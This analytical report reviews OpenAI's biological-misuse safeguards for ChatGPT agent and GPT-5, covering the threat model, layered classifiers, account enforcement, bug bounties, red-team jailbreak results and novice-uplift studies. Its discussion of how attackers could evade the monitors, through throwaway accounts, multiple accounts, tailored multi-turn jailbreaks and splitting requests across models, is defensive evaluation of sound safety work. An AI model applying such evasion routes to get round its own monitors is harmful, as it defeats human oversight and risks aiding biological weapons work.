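This work identified two pathways. In the first, the model helps novices acquire, or create and use, a known biological threat, which is the danger the High threshold describes. In the second, the model helps experts create, modify or deploy a known threat. OpenAI had considered this second risk limited in April, but the specialists it consulted on the threat model considered it a further concern, so the company decided to guard against it before launch too.

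OpenAI then divided the process of acquiring or modifying a known respiratory virus into phases and listed dozens of techniques an attacker might use. It called a step critical if failing at it would greatly slow attackers or make them give up, several types of attacker commonly take it, and AI could help with it a lot. It called a step semi-critical if AI could help with it but some attackers could do without it. This analysis let OpenAI aim its protections at particular kinds of help without restricting most of biology.

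OpenAI's most important judgment was that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently and use it for weeks or months to cause harm. If that is right, a single leaked answer does little damage, and OpenAI has many chances to notice the attacker. The company acknowledged that its threat analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and about the kind of help AI gives. It published no study to support the estimate of weeks or months.

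The 2026 laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gives the estimate some support. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and very few finished the core sequence. Those with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the study. A novice who needs that much help gives a monitoring system many prompts to examine. An expert would probably need much less, so the estimate is less secure for the second pathway than for the first.

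### Three categories of biological content

OpenAI used the threat model to define categories of biological content. It used the same categories to train the agent, build the automated monitors and pick out accounts for human review.

| Category | What it covers | What an ordinary user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use | A refusal |
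| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, propagation, stabilization or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent | At most a general answer, without detailed steps |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work | An answer |

Teran likened the scheme to a traffic light. The middle category is difficult because it includes vaccine and drug research. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and the agent cannot reliably tell them apart, so OpenAI withheld the details from both. It planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version later, through a trusted access program.

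### The layers of protection

For the first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

The second layer is a pair of automated monitors that run on all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. A fast classifier detects whether text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to a slower reasoning model, which assigns it to one of the categories and so determines whether the user may see it. This saves OpenAI from running an expensive model on every request, but biological content that the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

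The third layer applies to accounts. OpenAI scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat, and human reviewers, including experts on such threats, help decide whom to ban. OpenAI also tries to stop one person from coming back under several accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

Finally, OpenAI set up a team to fix jailbreaks that turn up after release. The team learns of them from social media, the agent's traffic and a bounty program. It can check that a jailbreak is reproducible, update the monitors and decide whether the model needs retraining.

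OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that made the agent answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI chose who could take part and required participants to keep their findings confidential. When OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program, it doubled the top reward to $50,000 but gave no results from earlier rounds.

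OpenAI based three claims on these protections. The first two, robustness and enforcement, match the framework's claims about robustness and usage monitoring. The third was that security controls would make it harder to steal a helpful-only version. It took the place of a claim of trust-based access, which OpenAI could hardly make for a product open to the general public. OpenAI described the security controls only in general terms, and outside critics found the description too vague to assess.

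### How often the model and the monitors failed

OpenAI tested the training and the monitors separately, using different material for each. In the table, a safe response is either a refusal or an answer too general to act on.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Difficult prompts from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Safe response rate of 0.879 |
| Safety training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | Safe response rate of 0.969 |
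| Topical classifier | Examples representing ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, and borderline dual-use cases, labeled by biologists | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

The agent gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts, compared with 22.1% for o4-mini, the only other model in OpenAI's comparison. A comparison with o3, the agent's closer relative, would have been more informative. OpenAI published o3's results a few weeks later in its GPT-5 system card. o3 gave unsafe responses to 17.1% of the red teamers' prompts and 10.1% of the prompts that resembled real traffic. The new training therefore brought a modest improvement on the red teamers' prompts, which were the hardest, and a larger one on the other set.

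OpenAI set the topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, one of the few efficacy thresholds it has made public. It gave no threshold for the reasoning monitor, so outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor's recall of 0.838 was better or worse than SAG had required. About a third of the monitor's flags on the test set were false alarms. OpenAI accepted this to miss fewer dangerous exchanges, and warned that the monitors would sometimes block safe uses.

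Some arithmetic shows what the layers might achieve together. Dangerous content has to get past both monitors, and they would jointly catch 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%, of it. They would miss the other 19.6%. If the model gives an unsafe answer to 12.1% of difficult prompts, and the monitors fail independently of the model, then the share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer the user can see is

0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024,

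or about 2.4%. With the prompts that resemble real traffic, the same calculation gives 0.6%.

One reason these figures are only illustrative is that the rates come from different test sets. The topical classifier's recall was measured on ordinary traffic and would probably be lower against someone trying to disguise the subject. The reasoning monitor's recall was measured on examples OpenAI picked for their difficulty, so it would probably be higher on typical dangerous requests. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which is larger.

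Independence is even harder to justify, because a universal jailbreak may get past both the model and the monitors. The published rates are consistent with any share of prompts getting past both, from zero, if the monitors caught every prompt that defeated the model, to 12.1%, if they caught none of them.

An attacker can also try more than once. At 2.4% per attempt, someone who sent 29 difficult prompts would have an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. But on the same assumptions, the monitors would catch about four unsafe answers for each one they missed, so this person would soon have a suspicious record. How much this helps depends on how quickly OpenAI acts on the flags.

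### What the red teams found

OpenAI's largest human test for jailbreaks involved 16 experienced red teamers, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They used the agent through its web interface, with early versions of the monitors running. Each chose a scoring rubric based on one of the threat model's routes to a weapon, then tried to get the agent to produce conversations that scored as high as possible.

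The red teamers made 179 submissions. They judged the conversations in 110 of these unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI said that before release it had either patched each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

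The count would mean more if OpenAI had said how many of the 16 fell into each group. A patched case is a failure that OpenAI found in time. In an allowed case, the rubric indicated a serious risk but the policy permitted the answer, so it is unclear whether the rubric or the policy was wrong. OpenAI also did not report how many hours the 16 people worked, so the count cannot be used to measure success relative to the resources used, as the framework suggests.

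FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, reported spending 40 hours over two weeks on its testing. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the defenses but not all. It also warned that the protections relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still considered this sturdier than checking only the final answer, and concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. Forty hours is one working week, which is short compared with the weeks or months OpenAI expects a serious attacker to spend.

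The UK AI Security Institute used its special access to test the safeguards, beginning with o3 and an earlier set of them. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, it found seven universal attacks, which also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would send the institute the updated system for more testing.

The seven attacks are evidence of careful testing, and fixing the weaknesses they exposed made the agent safer. They also show that OpenAI's layers of protection had left at least seven general ways through. Readers could better judge how many remained if they knew whether each new attack took longer to find than the last, but OpenAI did not include that in the system card. The institute had not yet retested the patched system when the card came out.

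Eight weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August on the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI thought the protections had become substantially stronger. Toward the end of that period, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. An attacker without UK AISI's special access would probably have been banned before finding one.

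This is the best evidence that the safeguards improved, and it comes from testers skilled enough to judge. But it covers a period that continued after SAG's finding on the agent. The institute had also found faults in the product's configuration that let malicious content through without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these, but an attacker who used one before then would not have triggered the flags that OpenAI was counting on.

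### Did the protected agent help novices?

OpenAI also tested the first pathway directly by measuring whether people without biological training could get useful information from the protected agent. It first tried the method on experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety. A vendor then recruited contractors who had studied science or engineering subjects other than biology.

Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with those resources and the agent. The quizzes covered abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax, a bacterial disease. Each required 10 to 15 long written answers, with partial credit for specificity and completeness.

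The first two columns of results below are OpenAI's, with 95% confidence intervals and the number of people in brackets. The effect sizes in the last column are calculated from them.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48) | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33) | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.41) |

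The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The standard deviations can be calculated from the published 95% intervals, whose half-width is about 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For abrin, they are 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it, or 22.7 when pooled. Dividing the 5.8-point difference by 22.7 gives 0.26. With groups of 38 and 48 people, the standard error of *d* is about 0.22, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.26 gives the interval in the table. The calculation assumes the two groups that took each quiz were different people, which fits the group sizes OpenAI reported.

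OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect size of 0.6, which it called large, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so it concluded that the agent did not have a large effect on people's answers.

A high p-value in that test means only that OpenAI failed to show that the effect was above 0.6. Testing instead whether the effect was below 0.6 gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the anthrax quiz, which is good evidence against a large effect, and about 0.05 for the abrin quiz, which is borderline. Neither quiz rules out a moderate effect, since an effect of 0.4, equivalent to 9 to 11 points on the quizzes, lies inside both intervals.

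On abrin, scores were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it, possibly because some people gained a lot from the agent while others wasted time on refusals. The top scores matter more here than the mean, but OpenAI published only the means. The spread did not widen in the same way on anthrax, so the abrin result could be due to chance.

The test had other limitations. If everyone used the agent on their second quiz, as OpenAI's description suggests, practice or tiredness could have changed the scores. Neither quiz was about a respiratory virus, the threat that OpenAI had analyzed step by step. OpenAI fairly described the exercise as an imperfect proxy that gave "some additional reassurance".

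### Why OpenAI thought the risk was low enough

OpenAI did not claim to have found every universal jailbreak. It acknowledged that someone might discover a new one after release, and argued that this risk was sufficiently minimized. The argument has four steps:

1. To cause severe harm, an attacker has to keep getting dangerous help from the agent for weeks or months, which takes a universal jailbreak.
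2. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find.
3. People who try to get dangerous content may lose their accounts, and OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police.
4. If someone does find a universal jailbreak and it becomes public, OpenAI expects to learn of it and fix it.

This structure is sensible because no single protection has to be perfect. An attacker has to find a way through, avoid a ban while looking for it, and keep it working long enough to matter. The laboratory trial suggests that the first step is plausible for novices, but the evidence for the other three is uneven.

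The second step has the most support. Skilled testers succeeded only with effort, and the UK institute had help that no ordinary attacker would get. Still, the difficulty of finding jailbreaks does not show that none were left. In August, OpenAI reported that the institute had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection on GPT-5, which used the same monitors as the agent. OpenAI was still patching it at the time, and said that creating it would have raised numerous flags and eventually led to a ban.

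OpenAI therefore relies on the third step, enforcement, to deal with such discoveries, but it published much less about this step. It sent two days of red-team traffic through its review process. All the red teamers active on those days ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them. The result is good, but the test was easy, because the red teamers were sending many harmful requests and, as far as OpenAI reported, were not trying to avoid a ban.

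The framework suggests harder tests of enforcement, including how quickly human reviewers respond and whether red teamers can create multiple accounts undetected. OpenAI reported neither for the agent. Slow review may not be a serious problem, because a ban after several days would still interrupt a project that takes months. Repeat accounts are more worrying. OpenAI said it had measures against them but gave no evidence of how well those measures worked.

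The institute's experience suggests that developing a jailbreak sets off many flags, but using one that reliably evades the monitors may set off very few. An attacker could develop a jailbreak on accounts they expect to lose and then use it from a new one, or get it from someone else. Enforcement would then give little protection, and OpenAI would have to find and fix the jailbreak.

That is the fourth step, which covers what OpenAI calls "publicly discovered jailbreaks". The bounty and the watch on social media can find a jailbreak only if someone reports or shares it. If an attacker keeps one secret, OpenAI would have to detect it in the agent's traffic after its monitors had already missed it. The bounty also could not have supplied evidence for SAG's finding, because testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the release.

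OpenAI gave no figure for how long it takes to patch a new jailbreak, though the framework also lists this as a possible measure. The nearest published example involves a different kind of flaw. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack that took control of another user's agent session in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That is an encouraging response to a detailed report from a trusted partner, but it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would learn of a jailbreak that nobody reports.

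In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had published a reasonable plan and "decent evidence" that its safeguards against misuse were fairly robust, but not a complete and valid safety case. That seems right. The evidence suggests that a casual attacker would be unlikely to succeed, and a skilled but impatient one fairly unlikely, but it is much less informative about a patient attacker with several accounts and a private jailbreak. SAG could reasonably accept that gap for a model that may not have reached High, but the same evidence would be weak support for releasing a model that clearly had.

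### The other risks OpenAI accepted

OpenAI named four further risks and gave a reason for accepting each. The first was that the agent might give out some high-risk content that the policy doesn't restrict, because experts disagree about where to draw the line on dual-use research. OpenAI considered this acceptable because its policy was more likely to block harmless questions than to allow dangerous ones.

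The tests support the claim of caution, since the red teamers reported 25 needless refusals and the reasoning monitor raised many false alarms. But this excess caution does not make up for allowing content that should be refused, and the red-team results may include an example of that. OpenAI cleared the 16 high-scoring submissions partly by deciding that some of the content was allowed. Those decisions may have been correct, but these are the cases where a mistake in the policy would show up.

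The second risk was that a user might briefly see forbidden information while the agent was working, for instance in a summary of its reasoning, even if the monitors then blocked the final answer. OpenAI believed such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to enable harm. This is plausible for a short summary, but OpenAI cited no test of it. It left this risk out of the equivalent list for GPT-5 a few weeks later.

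The third risk came from the trusted access program, because the system's safety would partly depend on the people who received the less restricted agent. OpenAI called the risk minimal because of the program's strict conditions and vetting. The program did not exist yet, so OpenAI was judging a plan, and SAG could not have had any record of how the vetting worked.

The last risk was that a user might collect dangerous information gradually, by asking for a little more detail each time or by combining harmless-looking answers from separate sessions. OpenAI thought this risk was low, "as demonstrated by" the novice test. This is the weakest of its reasons, because someone with an hour to answer 10 to 15 questions has little chance to build up knowledge over many sessions. The test also doesn't rule out a moderate benefit even within the hour.

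A later study shows how much time could matter. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several AI models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and compared them with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. The study included o3 and models from Google and Anthropic, but not ChatGPT agent, so it does not measure the agent's protections. It also had only 57 participants, and its tasks were done on a computer.

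The study's participants could switch between different companies' models and check one against another, which points to a risk that OpenAI's safeguards cannot address. If an attacker did the same, OpenAI would see only some of the requests, and those might look harmless.

Better written answers do not necessarily lead to success in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the models ran without safety classifiers, so participants had easier access to detailed help than the agent's users were supposed to have. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. OpenAI may therefore have been right that gradual leaks posed little danger in July 2025. If so, the reason would be that the practical work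 remained hard, which OpenAI's written quizzes could not test.

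## GPT-5: applying the finding to a wider release and an API

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 became the general system behind ChatGPT, whereas the agent was a single product for long tasks. According to its system card, GPT-5 combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, that reasons before it answers. An automatic router chooses between them, and smaller "mini" versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit.

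OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, including its "pro" setting, which uses more computing power to work on an answer in parallel. It ran the biological monitors on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not describe such monitoring for gpt-5-main or for gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest version available to developers.

SAG therefore had to decide whether safeguards built for the agent were also good enough for a much more general release. It also had to judge the release of gpt-5-thinking through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets developers send requests to a model from their own software. OpenAI had never before offered API access to a model it treated as High in biology. In ChatGPT, OpenAI deals directly with the person typing, but through the API it deals with a developer, whose app may pass on messages from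 many people OpenAI knows nothing about.

SAG recommended the High label and found the safeguards sufficient. As with the agent, it relied on an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI summarized in the system card.

### A label adopted for readiness

OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it described the model as still "on the cusp" of that ability. It had justified the agent's High label by arguing that a series of small gains might have carried its models over the threshold. It gave a different reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High, which was "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates, since these might make the model more capable.

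The earlier argument would have been hard to repeat, because gpt-5-thinking was not clearly better at biology than o3. SecureBio, which had also tested the agent, ran both models on several sets of questions.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
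| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

The helpful-only versions of the two models also performed similarly. On a long DNA design task for virology, they scored 0.825 and 0.830. On a laboratory automation task, the GPT-5 version scored 0.15, compared with 0.22 for both o3 and experienced humans. SecureBio's staff also probed the models by hand and found them broadly similar.

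OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. o3 was still the best model on the tacit-knowledge questions, and ChatGPT agent was still the best at fixing faulty published procedures. gpt-5-thinking came first on a new test, TroubleshootingBench, but beat o3 by only one percentage point. For this test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures from their own laboratory work that are not available online, and devised three questions about errors in each. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. It had published no such threshold for ChatGPT agent's biology tests, so it was slightly more open this time.

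Readiness is a sensible reason to turn safeguards on early. Monitors, reviewers and procedures for banning users all need testing, and it is better for OpenAI to discover their faults while a model is borderline than when one is clearly dangerous. But using the High label for this reason makes it even less informative about capability. OpenAI was now treating a model roughly equal to o3 as High, although SAG had placed o3 below High in April.

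The possibility of more capable updates also complicates the finding on safeguards. SAG is supposed to consider the model's capability when it decides whether protections are sufficient, and the model it judged in August was on the cusp of High capability. The updates OpenAI was preparing for might be well past that threshold. OpenAI did not specify how much better gpt-5-thinking could become before SAG would have to judge its safeguards again.

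### What OpenAI added and what it carried over

The main change to the model was a training method called safe-completions. The older method trained a model either to answer a request or to refuse it. This works well against openly malicious requests but is unreliable when users hide their purpose. It also suits biology poorly, because many questions are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. With safe-completions, OpenAI trained the model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its answer within the safety policy, so the model relies less on guessing the user's intent.

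OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking was safer than o3 on dual-use questions, made less severe mistakes when it failed, and was more helpful overall. The method's drawback is that a partial answer, unlike a flat refusal, is safe only if the model correctly judges how much detail is too much.

The other additions were for the API. OpenAI created a field called "safety_identifier", in which a developer can enter a code for each end user. If OpenAI then detects malicious use, it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. It can hold back answers until the monitors have checked them, interrupt an answer, or reject all further requests from that user.

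The field was optional at launch. OpenAI planned to recommend it to developers whose traffic contained repeated requests for harmful biological information, and reserved the right to revoke their access if they declined. OpenAI could also require identity or payment details from developers, and it watched for signs that they were trying to bypass the safeguards.

Some API customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep the model's output. OpenAI still screens that output for biological and chemical risks and can act on what it detects, but human reviewers cannot read the conversations later. This matters because OpenAI expects a serious attacker to need weeks or months, and the best sign of such a person may be a pattern across many exchanges. OpenAI could keep a record of flags without keeping the text, but it didn't say whether it does.

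OpenAI reused almost everything else from the agent: the threat model, the categories of biological content, the enforcement process, the plan for fixing new jailbreaks, and both automated monitors. Because the monitors were the same models, OpenAI "did not conduct additional testing on these mitigations" and reprinted the agent's results.

The framework allows this kind of reuse, and it makes sense to keep a monitor that works, but the old measurements may no longer apply. OpenAI had tested the first monitor, which picks out biology, on examples meant to represent ordinary traffic, and requests that software sends through an API can look quite different from a person's chat with an assistant. Safe-completions may also give the second monitor more hard cases. If the model more often gives a general answer where it used to refuse, the monitor has to classify more answers that might be slightly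 too detailed, and OpenAI had counted such borderline cases among the difficult ones when it tested the monitor for the agent.

Several of the red-team exercises on GPT-5 included the monitors. Those exercises provide some evidence that the monitors worked with the new model, but they don't replace a new measurement of how much dangerous content the monitors miss.

### How well the model refused

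OpenAI repeated its two tests of safety training on the same sets of prompts it had used for the agent. The figures are the share of responses that were safe.

| Test material | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
| Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

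In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared the new models only with o3, which they beat on both sets of prompts. Compared with the agent, gpt-5-thinking had a lower unsafe share on the red teamers' prompts (7.9%, down from 12.1%) but a higher one on the realistic prompts (4.3%, up from 3.1%). OpenAI gave no sample sizes, so the rise could be noise.

The two monitors together miss about 19.6% of dangerous content, going by the agent's results. If they fail independently of the model, which is a doubtful assumption, the share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer the user can see is

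0.079 × 0.196 ≈ 0.015

for the difficult set and 0.043 × 0.196 ≈ 0.008 for the realistic one. The same calculation for the agent gave 0.024 and 0.006. On these figures, GPT-5 was about as well protected as the agent, and SAG was extending its finding to a wider release without much of an increase in measured robustness.

OpenAI also asked people who held or were working toward PhDs to create harmful conversations about biological weapons with gpt-5-thinking and o3, and to judge which model was safer. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.2% to 66.9%. About 200 independent comparisons would produce an interval that wide.

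OpenAI gave the effect size as 0.40, using Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

It got 0.40 by comparing the 60% for gpt-5-thinking with the 40% for o3, but these aren't independent results, since the two shares must add up to 100%. It is more natural to compare 60% with the 50% expected if the models were equally safe, which gives an *h* of 0.20, small by the usual convention.

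In a second exercise, red teamers tried to get the most complete answers they could about biological weapons, as scored on ten rubrics. GPT-5 and o3 scored similarly, though o3 often revealed slightly more. Both exercises suggest that GPT-5 was somewhat safer than o3, but they don't establish that it was safe enough, because SAG had never had to find o3's safeguards sufficient for a model treated as High in biology.

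### How hard the API was to break

A third exercise was more useful because it measured how much effort an attack takes. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biological fields to look for jailbreaks through the API. About half had experience trying to jailbreak OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the others for their backgrounds in computational biology. They worked over a ten-day period and shared discoveries in a group chat.

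The red teamers reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours of work. Most of the reports contained some forbidden biological content, but OpenAI judged that only three contained specific, actionable information that would be practically useful for developing a weapon. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

OpenAI had published no such rate for its red teamers' work on the agent. The new figures partly address Stein-Perlman's complaint in *ChatGPT Agent*, where he pointed out that once OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities its testers found, nobody could tell how hard it was to find more.

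These results are only moderately reassuring. For one skilled person, 127 hours is about three working weeks, and OpenAI's threat model assumes that a serious attacker will persist for weeks or months. The monitor is therefore essential, but three cases are weak evidence that it is reliable. A monitor that caught 83.8% of dangerous answers, as in OpenAI's test for the agent, would catch all three 59% of the time (0.838³ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI was also running a prototype of the monitoring system during the exercise, so the phrase "would have" suggests that OpenAI checked the three cases against the monitor afterward.

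The largest test took place on a public platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants made 28,367 attempts to get answers that scored on the ten rubrics. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the other two were grading errors rather than dangerous answers.

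If those two were harmless, the monitor missed none of 58 dangerous examples. By the statistical "rule of three", its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/58, or 5%. Even that is lower than the miss rate of about 16% in its earlier test (a recall of 83.8%), perhaps because that test used jailbreaks that had already beaten an earlier monitor. Most of Gray Swan's participants may also have concentrated on getting past the model's refusals, and a jailbreak designed for that will not necessarily get past a separate monitor. An attacker who sees the monitor blocking answers can start designing jailbreaks to beat it too.

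The 0.98% is also a rate per attempt, so someone can expect one success in about 102 attempts, which a determined person could make in a day. Blocking was the stronger protection, since the system blocked people every four messages on average. An attacker would probably trigger many flags before succeeding, and OpenAI could use them to ban the account.

Microsoft's AI Red Team tested gpt-5-thinking for several weeks with more than 70 experts and nearly a million automated conversations. The tests covered 18 areas of concern, including help for novices and experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Attacks tailored to the target and spread over several messages sometimes worked, but they took a lot of effort and generally produced only moderately harmful output. Microsoft did not report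 a separate result for biology.

### Weaknesses that OpenAI had not fixed at launch

FAR.AI, which had spent 40 hours on the agent, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through the API. It found several partial vulnerabilities and one general-purpose jailbreak that got past some of the layers. The jailbreak would have let testers extract some information, though in practice this would have triggered enforcement. FAR.AI also found a possible attack that got past the monitoring from start to finish but made the model's answers much worse. None of its attacks both evaded every layer and produced high-quality answers.

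This was a fairly good result for OpenAI. FAR.AI thought the monitor and some of the model's refusals were better than in earlier systems, though it also told OpenAI which parts of the defenses it considered brittle. OpenAI said it was acting on "some of these system vulnerabilities" and planned to strengthen the system after deployment. The card's section on residual risk would outline any vulnerabilities it had not addressed.

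The residual-risk section begins with the general risk that someone will discover "previously unknown universal jailbreaks" after release. It then covers gray areas in the content policy, gradual leaks of dangerous information, the planned trusted access program, and the API. It does not include any of FAR.AI's findings or the number of weaknesses still open.

That section also omits the UK AI Security Institute's most serious finding. The institute had found several jailbreaks that defeated gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output of most of them, but one got past every layer and was still "being patched" when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI mentioned this in its account of government testing, but when it explained why the safeguards were sufficient, it discussed only jailbreaks that nobody had yet found.

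OpenAI had a good reason to withhold technical details while a vulnerability remained unfixed. It could still have published how many weaknesses were unfixed, how serious they were and when it expected to fix them, since none of this would have helped an attacker. SAG may have had all of this in the internal report, but outsiders can't tell how it weighed a known failure against the requirement to be confident.

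There is a reasonable case for releasing the model anyway. The institute had special access that ordinary attackers lack, and gpt-5-thinking might not have been High at all. OpenAI also predicted that it would have banned anyone else who tried to create the attack. But in its later account of the joint work, OpenAI disclosed that it had switched off account bans for the institute's testers, so the exercise could not show how soon a ban would have come.

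The known attack still weakens the finding. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it had patched all seven universal attacks that the institute had found, but it released GPT-5 while a known attack was still unpatched. SAG could have recommended a short delay or a later start for the API. OpenAI did not disclose whether the group considered either option, or whether the patch was finished before most users got access.

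### The API and the borrowed novice test

OpenAI listed the API among its residual risks. It acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a developer is trying to extract dangerous information or one of the developer's users is doing so without the developer's knowledge. It considered the risk sufficiently minimized because it had automated and manual ways to distinguish the two cases and respond proportionately. OpenAI said its red teaming had validated this system.

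The red-team results in the card don't support a claim that specific. The testers measured how often people could get forbidden content and how often the monitors would block it. OpenAI didn't report testing whether it could correctly attribute a harmful request to a developer or an end user, or measuring how quickly it banned either.

OpenAI needs to know which user sent a request because its argument that the safeguards are sufficient relies on banning people who keep trying to get around them. If a developer does not use the identifier, OpenAI may see only one account sending both harmless and harmful requests. It can suspend the whole app, which cuts off innocent users, or let the app continue while it investigates. The identifier also comes from the developer, so it helps little if the developer is the attacker. OpenAI's checks on developers are meant to cover that case, but OpenAI said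 only that it "may" require identity information, without specifying when.

OpenAI dismissed the risk of gradual leaks by citing its test on novices, as it had for the agent. That test used ChatGPT agent, not GPT-5, and OpenAI reported no new version of the test. The card's summary, that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", is also stronger than the original result, which was at most evidence against a large effect. Because the participants used the agent itself, the test could not have revealed risks specific to the API, such as someone writing software to ask many small questions automatically.

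### What testers found after release

Several groups of researchers soon reported jailbreaking GPT-5 despite its new safety training, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. A general jailbreak may not get past the biological monitors, so these reports are mainly evidence about the first layer of protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a more relevant test. The rewards and the ten-question format were the same as for the agent. For the agent, OpenAI had specified only that the attack must work from a clean chat. For GPT-5, the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation, so the bounty tested the whole system and not just the model's refusals. Testing began on 16 September, 40 days after the model's release.

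Outsiders have learned little from the GPT-5 bounty. Participants again had to keep their findings confidential, and OpenAI did not announce whether anyone won. It might not have announced a winner even if there was one, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that GPT-5 withstood the challenge. When OpenAI made the bounty permanent in July 2026, it limited the program to newer models.

OpenAI reported in September that its team and the UK institute's team had met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The institute's findings led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, and train the monitors further. OpenAI also began testing the monitors against universal jailbreaks that the institute had found by hand and with automated methods. It did not say whether it had patched the attack left open in August.

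OpenAI was less careful in describing how much the biological safeguards had been tested. In September it reported more than 5,000 hours of such testing over three campaigns, but in the GPT-5 card it gave the same total for all external red teaming of gpt-5-thinking, which involved more than 400 people and included work on planning violent attacks and on hidden instructions that hijack a model. If the two figures refer to the same work, biology must have taken up well under 5,000 hours. The only biological tests of GPT-5 with published hours are the API exercise and FAR.AI's, which together took about 460 hours.

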